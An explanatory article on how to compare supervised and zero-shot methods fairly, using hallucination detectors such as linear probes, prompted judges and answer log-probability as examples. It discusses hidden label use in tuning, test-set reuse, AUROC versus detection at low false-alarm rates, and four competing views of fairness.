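# Fair comparison of supervised and zero-shot methods in machine learning evaluation

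## What supervised and zero-shot methods each get to use

Developers fit a supervised method to examples of the task with correct answers, called labels. They use a zero-shot method without any such fitting; today it is usually a large language model given only a written instruction. Researchers often run one of each on the same test and report which scored higher. The result is hard to interpret because the two methods rarely had the same labels, tuning or computation, and a gap in score may come from any of these differences. Researchers disagree about what would make the comparison fair. Much of the evidence comes from work on estimating language models' uncertainty, classifying their internal activations, and detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

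### Three detectors for one task

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". A detector is a program that scores each answer, giving higher scores to answers that are more likely to be wrong, so that an operator can withhold the highest-scoring ones or send them to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than thirty such detectors. This section uses three of them.

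The cheapest uses the model's own answer probability. A language model builds text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer. Long answers pile up lower totals, so a common version divides by the number of tokens, L, and flips the sign:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(\text{token}_l \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

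An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.51, and one with 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.11. The method is unsupervised because it doesn't need anyone to mark answers right or wrong. The term "unsupervised" covers both methods computed from a model's outputs alone and methods fitted to examples without their labels. This method's weakness is that a model can give a high probability to a popular mistake, such as "Sydney".

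A prompted judge is a zero-shot method that needs a second query. The developer shows a model the question and the answer and adds an instruction to judge the answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) uses the wording "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The probability of "No" is the score. In the version called P(True), the model that wrote the answer also judges it, and the choice is between "True" and "False".

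The supervised detector is a probe: a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model, meaning the long lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to the next token. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear form as a way to study what individual layers do, and by the time of the review by Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, it had become a standard tool for analysing language models. For wrong answers, a linear probe computes

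$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is an offset and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developer collects answers, marks each right or wrong, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the marks. SAPLMA, a well-known detector in the survey, does this with a small neural network in place of the single weighted sum.

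*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives a recent example, a probe that takes 2,560 activations, recorded before the model has written any code, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. The labels came from running the tests on 444 programming tasks, so they needed no human marking. The probe's AUROC (explained below; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the data, against 0.657 for a detector that used only the length of the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a result like this shows that the activations contain the information but leaves open whether the model uses it, though that hardly matters for a detector.

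Few-shot methods fall between the judge and the probe in how much labelled data they use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, orders the options by how much task data each uses. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, typically on thousands of labelled examples or more. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few demonstrations, usually 10 to 100, in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the instruction. A method's label budget is the number of labelled examples it uses for all purposes, so a judge whose prompt includes ten answers marked right or wrong has a label budget of at least ten.

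The literature uses these terms more loosely. Brown and colleagues complained that people had applied "zero-shot transfer" to methods that get demonstrations. In computer vision, zero-shot used to mean recognising categories of object absent from the training data, until *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) extended it to unseen datasets. Kang and colleagues class both the judge and the answer probability as unsupervised because neither needs training. Some detectors are hard to classify. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes its detector as needing no training on hallucination-labelled data, but the detector relies on a direction in activation space calibrated on fifty question-answer triples. If each triple is a question with a right answer and a wrong one, as the name suggests, the detector is supervised with very few labelled examples.

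### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the method on the training set, where "anything goes", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the method, for instance to decide which layer should supply the probe's activations or how to word the judge's instruction. They use the test set only after settling on one version, and they report that version's test score in the paper. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that if researchers pick a model because of its score on some data, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate, even if they called the data a test set.

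Reporting the test score of whichever version of a detector did best overstates its accuracy, because the winner is partly lucky. Suppose fifty versions are equally good, each right on 86% of cases in the long run. On a test set of 200 examples, chance alone typically moves a score by two or three points. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, calculate that the best of fifty independent scores will average 91.2%, about five points above the detector's true accuracy.

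The error can be far larger. In another of their scenarios, 60 examples have random labels and 10,000 columns of pure noise, so no method can truly do better than chance. Selecting the most promising columns using all 60 labels, and only then separating training from test examples, gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Repeating the selection within each training portion lowers it to 51.7%.

Experiments on ordinary tuning have found much smaller effects. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random settings and compared the test scores of the one that did best on the validation set and the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small paraphrase-detection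 task. Most of these gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Years earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting from reusing the same held-out data.

These findings are compatible. The fifty imaginary detectors were equal and independent, so only luck decided which scored highest. Real settings differ in quality, and the best one tends to score highest on any reasonable sample. On CIFAR-10, choosing on validation data and choosing on test data gave the same setting in nearly half the runs. The risk of choosing a setting by luck grows with the number of options and shrinks with the number of labelled examples used to choose among them, and the noise scenario is extreme in both respects. Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, which doesn't use earlier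 scores. A person who revises a prompt after each look at the test results could do more harm.

Choosing settings on the test set barely changed the ranking of the models when it was done for all of them, but when it was done for only some, those models had an advantage.

In practice, an evaluation set can be only partly independent of a model's development. *Zuse* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, states that its developers had test scores for five versions available while making decisions, and that independence from selection "cannot be claimed". *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, sorts its evaluation sets by whether failures on them shaped the training data, whether the developers used them to choose a version, or neither.

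Information from the test set can leak even without labels. Baygin and colleagues rescale 240 synthetic measurements and get 88.3% accuracy when they use averages over all the data, including the test cases, but 82.5% when they use averages from the training portion alone. They built the data to make the effect large. Still, an unsupervised method fitted to unlabelled test examples has used information that is unavailable to a method kept strictly separate from the test set.

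### What a method can draw on

Labels for fitting are the resource that papers most often declare. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from four decades of work on evaluation and sorted the complaints into 22 kinds. Among the recurring ones are repeated use of test sets, unequal amounts of training data, test material that had already entered a model's training, and undisclosed development budgets. For the three detectors, the full account looks roughly like this:

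| Resource | Trained probe | Prompted judge | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting | Often hundreds or thousands | None | None |
| Labels for choosing settings | Layer, token position, type of classifier | Wording, choice of judge model | Whether and how to adjust for length |
| Labels for the alarm threshold | Usually some | Usually some | Usually some |
| Earlier exposure to the task | In the training of the model under study | In the training of the judge | In the training of the model under study |
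| Computation in training | One model run per labelled answer, then a quick fit | None | None |
| Computation in use | A small calculation | Another run of a language model | Almost none |
| Access to the model | Internal activations | Text, or the probability of "Yes" and "No" | Token probabilities |
| Developer's effort | Collecting labels, trying layers | Writing and trying prompts | Little |

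Undeclared labels, which influence a method described as using none, enter in the second row. Someone who tries twenty instructions on labeled examples and keeps the best has used those labels, even though no model weights changed. The tuning budget measures effort as the number of settings tried, or the hours spent trying them, before a result is published.

Access to a model can determine which methods can be tested on it. Kang and colleagues could run SAPLMA on LLaMA-3 8B, whose weights are public, but had to leave its column blank for GPT-4o-mini, which is available only as a service. The computation needed at use also varies, even among detectors that don't use labels. Semantic entropy, for example, needs several sampled answers to each question to measure how much their meanings vary.

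### Two ways to score a detector

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Here the positives are wrong answers. With n₁ wrong answers and n₀ right ones, the calculation goes through every possible pair, as in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026):

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score}}{n_1 \times n_0}$$

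A tie conventionally counts as half a correct ordering. On 1,000 trivia questions answered by LLaMA-3 8B, Kang and colleagues report 0.850 for SAPLMA and 0.727 for P(True), so the probe ordered a random pair correctly 85% of the time and the judge about 73%.

An operator, though, has to set a threshold and handle the resulting alarms. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of wrong answers caught when the threshold is set so that one in a hundred right answers triggers a false alarm. A simplified example with invented scores has ten right answers and five wrong ones, and allows one false alarm, a rate of 10%.

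| | Scores of the ten right answers | Scores of the five wrong answers | AUROC | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95, 90, 30, 28, 25, 20, 18, 15, 10, 5 | 93, 75, 70, 65, 60 | 0.82 | 1 of 5 |
| Detector B | 85, 50, 48, 45, 42, 40, 38, 30, 20, 10 | 95, 92, 90, 25, 15 | 0.66 | 3 of 5 |

Detector A orders 41 of the 50 pairs correctly, while B orders only 33 correctly. But two right answers rank near the top of A's list. To keep the lower-scoring one from raising an alarm, the operator must set the threshold above 90, which leaves four of the five wrong answers below it. B needs a threshold just above 50, and three wrong answers score well above that. A is therefore better for sorting answers, but B is better for catching wrong answers while raising few enough alarms for people to check.

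Such reversals sometimes occur in real data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, and for one of its nine anomaly types, the detector with the best AUROC did not have the fewest false alarms at a 95% detection rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that jailbreak detectors can have high AUROC but detect poorly at low false-alarm rates.

AUROC also doesn't reflect the data needed to choose a threshold. An image detector tested in *REALIS* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.81 on the hardest images but caught only 12% of the AI-generated ones at the default threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly every image below that. Choosing a better threshold takes data, often a separate calibration set. For a detector of wrong answers, if that set has fewer than 100 right answers, a single false alarm exceeds a 1% false-alarm rate.

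### A four-point lead

A paper might print this table, which is also invented:

| Method | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 2,000 | 0.84 |
| Prompted judge | 0 | 0.80 |

Before concluding that probes detect wrong answers better than judges do, a reader would need to know:

- whether anyone compared prompts for the judge on marked answers, and how many answers, since the zero may count only labels for fitting;
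- whether the 2,000 includes the labels used to choose the probe's layer;
- what the probe scores with 50 labels, or 200;
- whether the test questions come from the same source as the probe's training questions;
- whether the judge's model met these questions, or labelled tasks much like them, in its own training;
- how many settings the researchers tried for each method, and whether they looked at test scores along the way;
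- whether a stronger judge was available, and whether something as crude as answer length would have matched the probe;
- how many wrong answers each method catches at 1% false alarms, and which data set the threshold;
- what each costs to run, and what the 2,000 labels cost to collect;
- how many answers the test contained. With 500, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about four points either way, and the margin on the gap depends on how often the two detectors fail on the same answers.

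## Four views of a fair comparison

Readers who know all of this about the probe and the judge could still disagree about whether the comparison was fair. Some researchers want both methods to get the same resources. Others want each method set up the way a competent user would set it up. Others want scores at many budgets instead of one, and a few decline to rank supervised methods against unsupervised ones. Much of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers debated this question years before they used language models to grade answers.

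### Equal resources

The case for equal resources is that differences in set-up can be larger than the effect under study. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) measured both for neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. On CIFAR-10, the best search method beat randomly sampled designs by 0.69 percentage points, while switching from the simplest training recipe to the most advanced changed the result by more than 3 points. A paper that introduced a new search method along with a new recipe could easily credit the search with a gain that came from the recipe.

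Oliver and colleagues found the same problem in semi-supervised learning, which fits a model to a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually test it by hiding most of the labels in a labelled dataset. The natural baseline is the same model fitted only to the remaining labels, but papers often neglected this baseline. Two papers reported baseline error rates of 34.85% and 20.66% for supposedly the same model on the same 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

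*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) tested every method on the same network and gave each one, and the baseline, 1,000 trials of automated tuning. An earlier paper had reported that a method called the Π-model cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new set-up, the Π-model cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gain fell from 22.5 percentage points to 3.9. Most of that change came from the better baseline, but about 4 points came from the Π-model doing worse than in the original paper, perhaps because the shared network didn't suit it.

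Oliver and colleagues also objected to the size of the validation sets. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, many papers fitted their models to 1,000 labels and then tuned them on about 7,000 more. Anyone who really had 8,000 labels would use most of them for fitting. With a realistic validation set, tuning becomes much harder. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of examples that guarantees an error estimate within one point of the truth with 95% confidence:

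$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

This is a worst-case figure, so they also ran an experiment. With 100 validation examples, a tenth of the training set, they couldn't reliably tell the methods apart, even when they compared methods on the same examples. With 1,000 they could see some differences. They suggested that extensive tuning on so little data "may be somewhat futile". But most of their experiments kept the large validation sets, as was common practice.

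In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2024), Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether tuning is futile when the validation set is no larger than the training set. They compared 13 methods that use unlabelled images with three supervised baselines. For images of kidney cells, they used 400 labels for training and 400 for validation. An earlier benchmark had trained on 400 or 80 labels from the same collection but tuned on 23,640.

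They also replaced the 1,000 trials with a fixed number of hours on one graphics processor, between 25 and 100 depending on the dataset, because methods train at very different speeds. If one method takes an hour per trial and another takes ten, 1,000 trials would need 1,000 hours for the fast method and 10,000 for the slow one. A limit of 100 hours would allow 100 trials of the fast method and ten of the slow one. Neither rule is neutral, but few laboratories outside industry could run 1,000 trials in any case.

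All 16 methods improved on test data as tuning went on, so a validation set of a few hundred images was enough to be useful. MixMatch did best overall, whereas the earlier benchmark had ranked FixMatch and FlexMatch well above it. The two benchmarks used partly different datasets, so the tuning rules may not fully explain the change in ranking.

Some researchers want to equalise background knowledge too. *DOGMA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identifies cell types from gene activity with the help of published biological classifications. To check the method's lead on cell types absent from training, the researchers gave rival methods a graph built from one of these classifications, and the lead held on all three benchmarks. This only partly equalised background knowledge, because their method also uses a catalogue of gene functions. Without any of this knowledge, its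 score on human cells fell from 0.66 to 0.42, below the 0.63 of a plain nearest-neighbour method.

### Each method as a practitioner would use it

Requiring equal resources can remove what makes a method useful. People choose a judge because it works before anyone has collected labels, and a probe because it can use labels to improve accuracy. If neither detector may use labels, the probe can't be trained. If both must use 2,000 labels, the judge's labels either go unused or the judge becomes a different method, such as a fine-tuned model.

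Even an identical training recipe can favour one side. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) compares two image networks, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, under two recipes, one optimised for each network. Both recipes used the same batch size and length of training. Each network was more accurate than the other when both were trained with the recipe designed for it. A researcher who used only one of the recipes for both networks could have called the comparison fair, but the choice of recipe would have determined which network won.

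*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) concludes from problems like this that the tuning procedure has to count as part of the method. Developers should therefore publish tuning instructions with the method, which they rarely do. The paper concedes that measuring the effort spent during development is "nearly impossible", but argues that hidden effort shouldn't matter if the finished method works on new tasks. That is a good answer when the test uses new tasks, but it doesn't help when the developers spent the hidden effort on the benchmark they report.

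Results from Oliver and colleagues show that the best choice in practice can differ from the winner of a controlled comparison. They trained a larger, heavily regularised network on only the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and its error rate was 13.4%. The best semi-supervised method on the shared network had an error rate of 13.1%. A copy of the shared network pretrained on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, did better than both at 12.1%, without extra tuning. Oliver and colleagues call the comparison with the larger network unfair, and it is if the aim is to measure what unlabelled images add. Someone who just needs a classifier would care more about the error rate and whether a new method adds anything to the tools already in use.

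The main difficulty with this view is that practitioners differ. On one of their medical tasks, detecting signs of glaucoma in retinal photographs, Huang and colleagues compared tuning each method for 100 hours with reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. Reusing settings required no validation labels, so the researchers used those labels for training too.

| Balanced accuracy on retinal photographs | Tuned for 100 hours | Settings from kidney cells | Settings from CIFAR-10 |
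|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 77.1% | 61.8% | Training failed |
| FlexMatch | 67.2% | 72.8% | 74.5% |

With the same 1,200 labels, MixMatch is the better choice for a hospital that can spend 100 hours on tuning, and FlexMatch is better for one that can't. Both hospitals would be using the methods sensibly.

Researchers often can't tune every competing method. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that decide which measurement to take next, mostly uses the settings from each method's original paper, on the grounds that full searches for every combination would be unrealistic. This respects the developers' choices, but they made those choices for other data.

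### A curve instead of a single point

If the better method depends on the budget, a paper can report scores at many budgets and let readers find their own. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gives a statistical reason for doing so. Papers often train a model many times and report the best run, which is partly lucky, like the best of the fifty equally good detectors. The more runs there are, the higher the best score tends to be. Suppose a method's accuracy is equally likely to land anywhere between 80% and 90%. The expected best of n runs is

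$$80 + 10 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 85% for one run and 89% for nine. A "best score" without a number of runs therefore doesn't describe the method.

The gap between methods can also depend on the number of labels, so a single comparison could show a large gap or almost none. When Oliver and colleagues varied the number of labels, the semi-supervised methods' scores converged as labels became plentiful. As labels became scarce on SVHN, one method held steady while the Π-model got steadily worse.

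Labels from a language model also take resources, which researchers can measure by counting calls to the model. *When Links Mislead* (2026) uses this measure to compare methods for classifying web pages and other linked items. With about the smallest number of calls, its method scored 63.0%, against 41.6% for a rival trained on randomly chosen items. With labels on half of the test items, the lead was smaller: another version of the method scored 71.3%, against 68.7% for the best rival.

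A label axis also settles some arguments about what counts as zero-shot. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) tests a model that classifies recordings, such as sensor readings, without changing its weights. But the model gets labelled examples as context, so it has a label budget like any other few-shot method, whether or not it is called zero-shot. With 10% of the data labelled, it scored 72.3%, against 71.2% for the best rival, and with 15% it scored 74.6%, against 72.9%.

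The dispute about tuning also applies to curves, since someone has to choose settings at every point. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses curves to find how many labels a trained classifier needs to overtake a zero-shot model. It warns that few-label results look too good if researchers chose the model on a large labelled development set. For example, a point plotted at 50 labels is misleading if another 5,000 were used to choose the settings. Curves also require many training runs, since five label budgets with five repeats each mean fitting 25 models for every setting tried.

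### No ranking across kinds of supervision

Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, tested nine mathematical accounts of how people group things into categories. Shani used each one to sort the same everyday items and compared the results with human judgements. Three of the nine used the human category labels in fitting.

| Account | Fitted to labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
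| Optimization | Yes | 0.833 |
| Probability | Yes | 0.798 |
| Geometry | No | 0.607 |
| Graph | No | 0.552 |
| Logic | Yes | 0.547 |
| Dynamical | No | 0.541 |
| Information | No | 0.538 |
| Algebra | No | 0.394 |
| Category theory | No | 0.249 |

Shani declines to treat the results as a ranking, for three reasons. First, the supervised accounts were trained on the kind of answer used in the test. Second, the accounts relied on different outside resources, so they covered different items. A knowledge graph included nearly all the items, but lists of properties that people associate with each item covered only 60–76%. Third, accuracy meant different things in the two groups, because supervised accounts predict named categories while unsupervised ones produce unnamed clusters. Shani had to pair these clusters with the human categories in whatever way gave the best match.

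The last of these problems is the easiest to fix, and Shani's protocol includes a matched accuracy for all nine accounts on the same held-out items. The others are harder to fix, because a method that consists of fitting to labels can't work without them, and a score on the 60% of items with known properties is weak evidence about the rest.

Shani compares the unsupervised accounts with each other and notes that the two best, geometry and graph, are the ones naturally suited to categorisation according to the paper's theory. But the graph account is only 0.011 ahead of the next one, and differences in coverage affect this comparison too, so sharing a kind of supervision isn't enough to make methods comparable.

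Refusing to rank the methods is reasonable when the aim is to understand each one, but less useful to an operator who has to install one detector. Using labels also doesn't guarantee a higher rank, since the logic account used them and scored below two accounts that didn't.

### The argument from handicap

Researchers who compare methods across kinds of supervision often point out that their own method had less supervision, which makes a win more impressive. This can be a good argument. Suppose a probe on layer 20 of a model, trained on 50 labels, beats a probe on layer 10 trained on 2,000, with everything else the same. More labels would probably have widened the lead, so this is strong evidence for layer 20. If the layer-20 probe had lost, we could conclude little, because either the layer or the shortage of labels could be the cause.

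The argument fails if the handicapped method had advantages elsewhere. *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (Pereira, dos Santos and Najman, 2026) presents FOSSeL, a method for aerial images that record hundreds of wavelengths at every pixel. The task is to identify the land cover at each pixel and flag any type that nobody has labelled. FOSSeL first fits a network to the whole image without labels, then freezes it and spreads the labels of 5, 10 or 15 marked pixels per known type to similar regions nearby.

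The paper compares FOSSeL with four supervised methods and says that it works at a "natural disadvantage" because it doesn't adapt its network to the labels. But the rivals had the same number of marked pixels. Leaving the network alone was a design choice, and other differences favoured FOSSeL:

- It trained for about 120,000 seconds per image, or 33 hours, while the rivals took between 141 and 4,824 seconds.
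- Pereira and colleagues chose its learning rate and the size of its image patches separately for each image. Two of the four rivals ran on their published defaults, and the other two got a few adjustments.
- They set its confidence threshold according to the number of marked pixels, guided by plots of how the threshold affected the score. Calculating that score takes labels for the supposedly unknown types as well as the known ones.
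- They entered it in three versions.

The main score, the H-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and unknown types. The best version of FOSSeL beat all four rivals on this score in eight of nine tests. Having three versions to choose from doesn't explain much of that, because one of them, SimProp, would have won seven tests by itself. The extra training and tuning might explain more, and the published scores can't rule that out. FOSSeL may well be the better method, but the handicap doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

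Pereira and colleagues also use the disadvantage to put FOSSeL's losses to one rival, CACL, in context. On an image of farmland in Indiana, CACL won the remaining test by 65.0 to 59.9, and its balanced accuracy was 3 to 7 points higher at all three label counts. The reason may be the frozen network, or it may be the image itself. The paper says elsewhere that pixels of one crop vary a great deal in this image. No result can count against the method if the handicap is used to excuse every loss as well as to make every win more impressive.

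The argument also assumes that the missing resource would have helped. Oliver and colleagues found that adding unlabelled images of the wrong classes could be worse than adding none. When labels do help, how much they help varies widely. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) compares models trained with and without labels. On images of handwritten digits, one classifier's median accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.75, while a random forest's fell from 0.83 to 0.29 when it was trained on random labels.

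A prompted judge that beats a probe trained on 2,000 labels is in a similar position to FOSSeL. The judge used fewer labels, but it used more computation per answer and may already have been trained on similar tasks.

### Four different questions

Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers say what they want to know. For the probe that scored 0.84 and the judge that scored 0.80, the views call for different experiments:

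| View | Experiment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | Give both the same marked answers and the same hours of tuning | Which idea makes better use of what it gets? |
| Practitioner's use | Have a competent user set up each one for the job, within the budget | Which tool should I buy? |
| Curve | Test both with 0, 50, 200 and 2,000 labels, and record the costs | Where does the better choice change? |
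| No ranking | Compare probes with probes and judges with judges | How good is each method of its kind? |

The answers can differ without contradicting each other. The judge might win with 50 labels and the probe with 2,000, while a company that already has marked answers from customer complaints might choose the probe. Errors arise when a paper draws a conclusion from one of these experiments that requires another. For example, a test of two finished products doesn't show which underlying idea is better.

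Some studies run more than one kind of comparison. *AFABench* reports results with a single predictor shared by all methods, and again with each method's own predictor where it has one. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), in which a language model proposes both a network design and a recipe for training it, reports scores with its own recipes and then retrains the designs with a rival's recipe. The designs still beat the rival on four of six tasks, so they account for much of the gain. Retraining takes little compute compared with the search, and it addresses the objection that the gain came from the training recipes.

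Other parts of the disagreement depend on facts that experiments can establish:

- How many labels go into choosing a zero-shot method's prompt, model or layer? If the number is large, the line between supervised and zero-shot methods is much less clear than a refusal to rank across it implies.
- How much of a zero-shot method's skill comes from labelled examples of the task in its earlier training? Equal label budgets mean little if one side used its labels years ago.
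- How many labels does the supervised method need to catch up? If ten are enough, or if a million are not, most users can do without a curve.
- Does the order stay the same on data from a new source? If it doesn't, neither equal labels nor equal hours on the original data will show which method to buy.
- How far does unequal tuning move a score, compared with the gap between the methods? The case for equal tuning is strong if the effect is several points and weak if it is a tenth of one.
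- Would a stronger version of the losing method have won?
- Which costs more over the life of a detector, collecting the labels or running the larger model?

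## Does a zero-shot method use labels when its settings are chosen?

A developer who chooses a judge's instruction by trying several on labeled answers has used those labels, even if the paper lists none. How misleading the omission is depends on how many labeled answers the developer used and how much using them raised the score.

### How labels get in

Suppose the developer has 500 marked answers and wants a detector that needs none. The marks can still affect the detector in several ways:

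- Prompt: the developer writes ten instructions, runs the judge with each one on the 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC.
- Layer: an unsupervised probe can read any layer of the model. The developer fits one probe per layer, scores them all against the marks and keeps the best.
- Stopping time: as training goes on, accuracy on new data often rises and then falls. The developer keeps the version saved at the peak, which only marked data can reveal.
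- Sign: some unsupervised probes sort answers into two groups without indicating which group is the correct one. The developer checks a few marks and reverses the scores if necessary.

Choosing among ten prompts uses at most log₂10, or 3.3, bits of information about the labels, and choosing a sign uses at most one bit. The 500 labels contain up to 500 bits, so selection uses far less label information than fitting can. But even one bit can improve the result substantially, since reversing the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 raises its AUROC to 0.8.

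A method can also use labels indirectly, when its developer copies settings that an earlier paper tuned on the same benchmark. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) raises this problem with TDA, a method that adapts to unlabelled images. TDA relies heavily on settings specific to each dataset, and there is no clear guidance on how to choose them for a new one.

### True few-shot learning

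Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much the language models of the time had benefited from hidden labels used to choose their settings. They distinguished "tuned" few-shot learning, where developers choose settings on a large validation set, from "true" few-shot learning, where developers have only the few given examples for everything, including choosing settings.

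Their main experiment tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind they had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. To choose a prompt by cross-validation, they put four of the examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They also tried minimum description length, which scores a prompt by how well the model predicts each example from only the ones before it.

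Both criteria barely beat picking a prompt at random. They closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and the prompts they chose were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best. For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation consistently improved the results.

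Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its held-out accuracy on about 120 examples for each kind of fact, so part of its lead is probably luck. The models are also old, so we can't infer from these figures how sensitive a judge built on a 2026 model is to the wording of its prompt.

They found the same problem with ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, which fine-tunes a language model on 32 labelled examples. Its developers had used validation data to choose when to stop training and what share of words to hide from the model during it. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these two settings on eight language tasks:

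| How they chose ADAPET's settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best combination on validation data | 77.2 |
| Random choice | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length, 32 examples | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation, 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Worst combination | 69.4 |

Without the validation data, ADAPET scored 2–10% lower across the tasks. Its average fell below the published scores (74.1 and 76.8) of two older methods that it had seemed to improve on. This comparison is not quite fair, because the older methods were not tested in the same way.

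Zero-shot results can also depend on labels used to choose settings. CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, became known for classifying ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. Perez and colleagues noticed from its public code that the developers had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million labelled images. The developers reported a gain of 5% from tuning the prompts alone.

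Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision about the method, including the choice of prompt and training objective. A tuned few-shot method should then be compared with a supervised method that uses the same total number of labels.

### Why a large validation set is worth so much

When a method's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n examples has a standard error of

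$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, this is about 7 points with 32 examples and 1.3 points with 1,000. Choosing between two prompts is a little easier than this suggests, because both prompts face the same examples and only those on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the choice. Suppose one prompt is right on 83% of answers and another on 80%, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of answers. If the developer keeps whichever does better and tosses a coin for ties, the chances are roughly:

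| Marked answers | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Chance of keeping the better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 points | 56% |
| 32 | 7.1 points | 70% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | Over 99% |

A developer with 1,000 marked answers can find a three-point improvement that a developer with 32 will often miss. The first developer could also have used those 1,000 answers to train a probe.

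### The same dispute in image classification

Researchers who adapt CLIP to a new task typically give it 1 to 16 labelled images per class, known as shots. Many of their methods have a setting that controls how much weight these images get relative to CLIP's zero-shot prediction, and the best value varies from task to task.

*A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) tested leading few-shot methods on one dataset using the settings that worked best on another. The methods did up to 21% worse than a simple linear probe whose weights started from CLIP's text descriptions. The paper argues that a method is incomplete if it can't choose its settings using only the few labeled examples it is given.

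According to the supplement to *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, the public code for TIP-Adapter searches for the method's settings on the test set for ImageNet and on a large validation set for other tasks. Even the range of values it searches depends on the task: 1.17 to 7 for ImageNet, and 10 to 50 for a collection of flower photographs. The best time to stop training also varies. The linear probe's test accuracy peaked at different points on different datasets, and training to the end usually lowered it. The labels available for choosing settings can far outnumber the ones a paper reports. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, a 16-shot method is reported as using 160 labels, while the standard validation set has 5,400.

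Later work has shown that some settings can be chosen without validation data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied classifiers that average a text description of each class with its few labelled images, in proportions set by a single number. Across 4,800 combinations of dataset, model, prompt and sample, they chose this number by leaving out one labelled image at a time. The result was within 0.9 points of the result obtained by choosing the number on the test set.

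This result is much better than the one Perez and colleagues got with cross-validation, probably because accuracy here changes smoothly with a single number, whereas prompts can differ in many ways. Few-shot image tasks also have more labels than the name suggests, since four shots in each of 100 classes make 400 labels.

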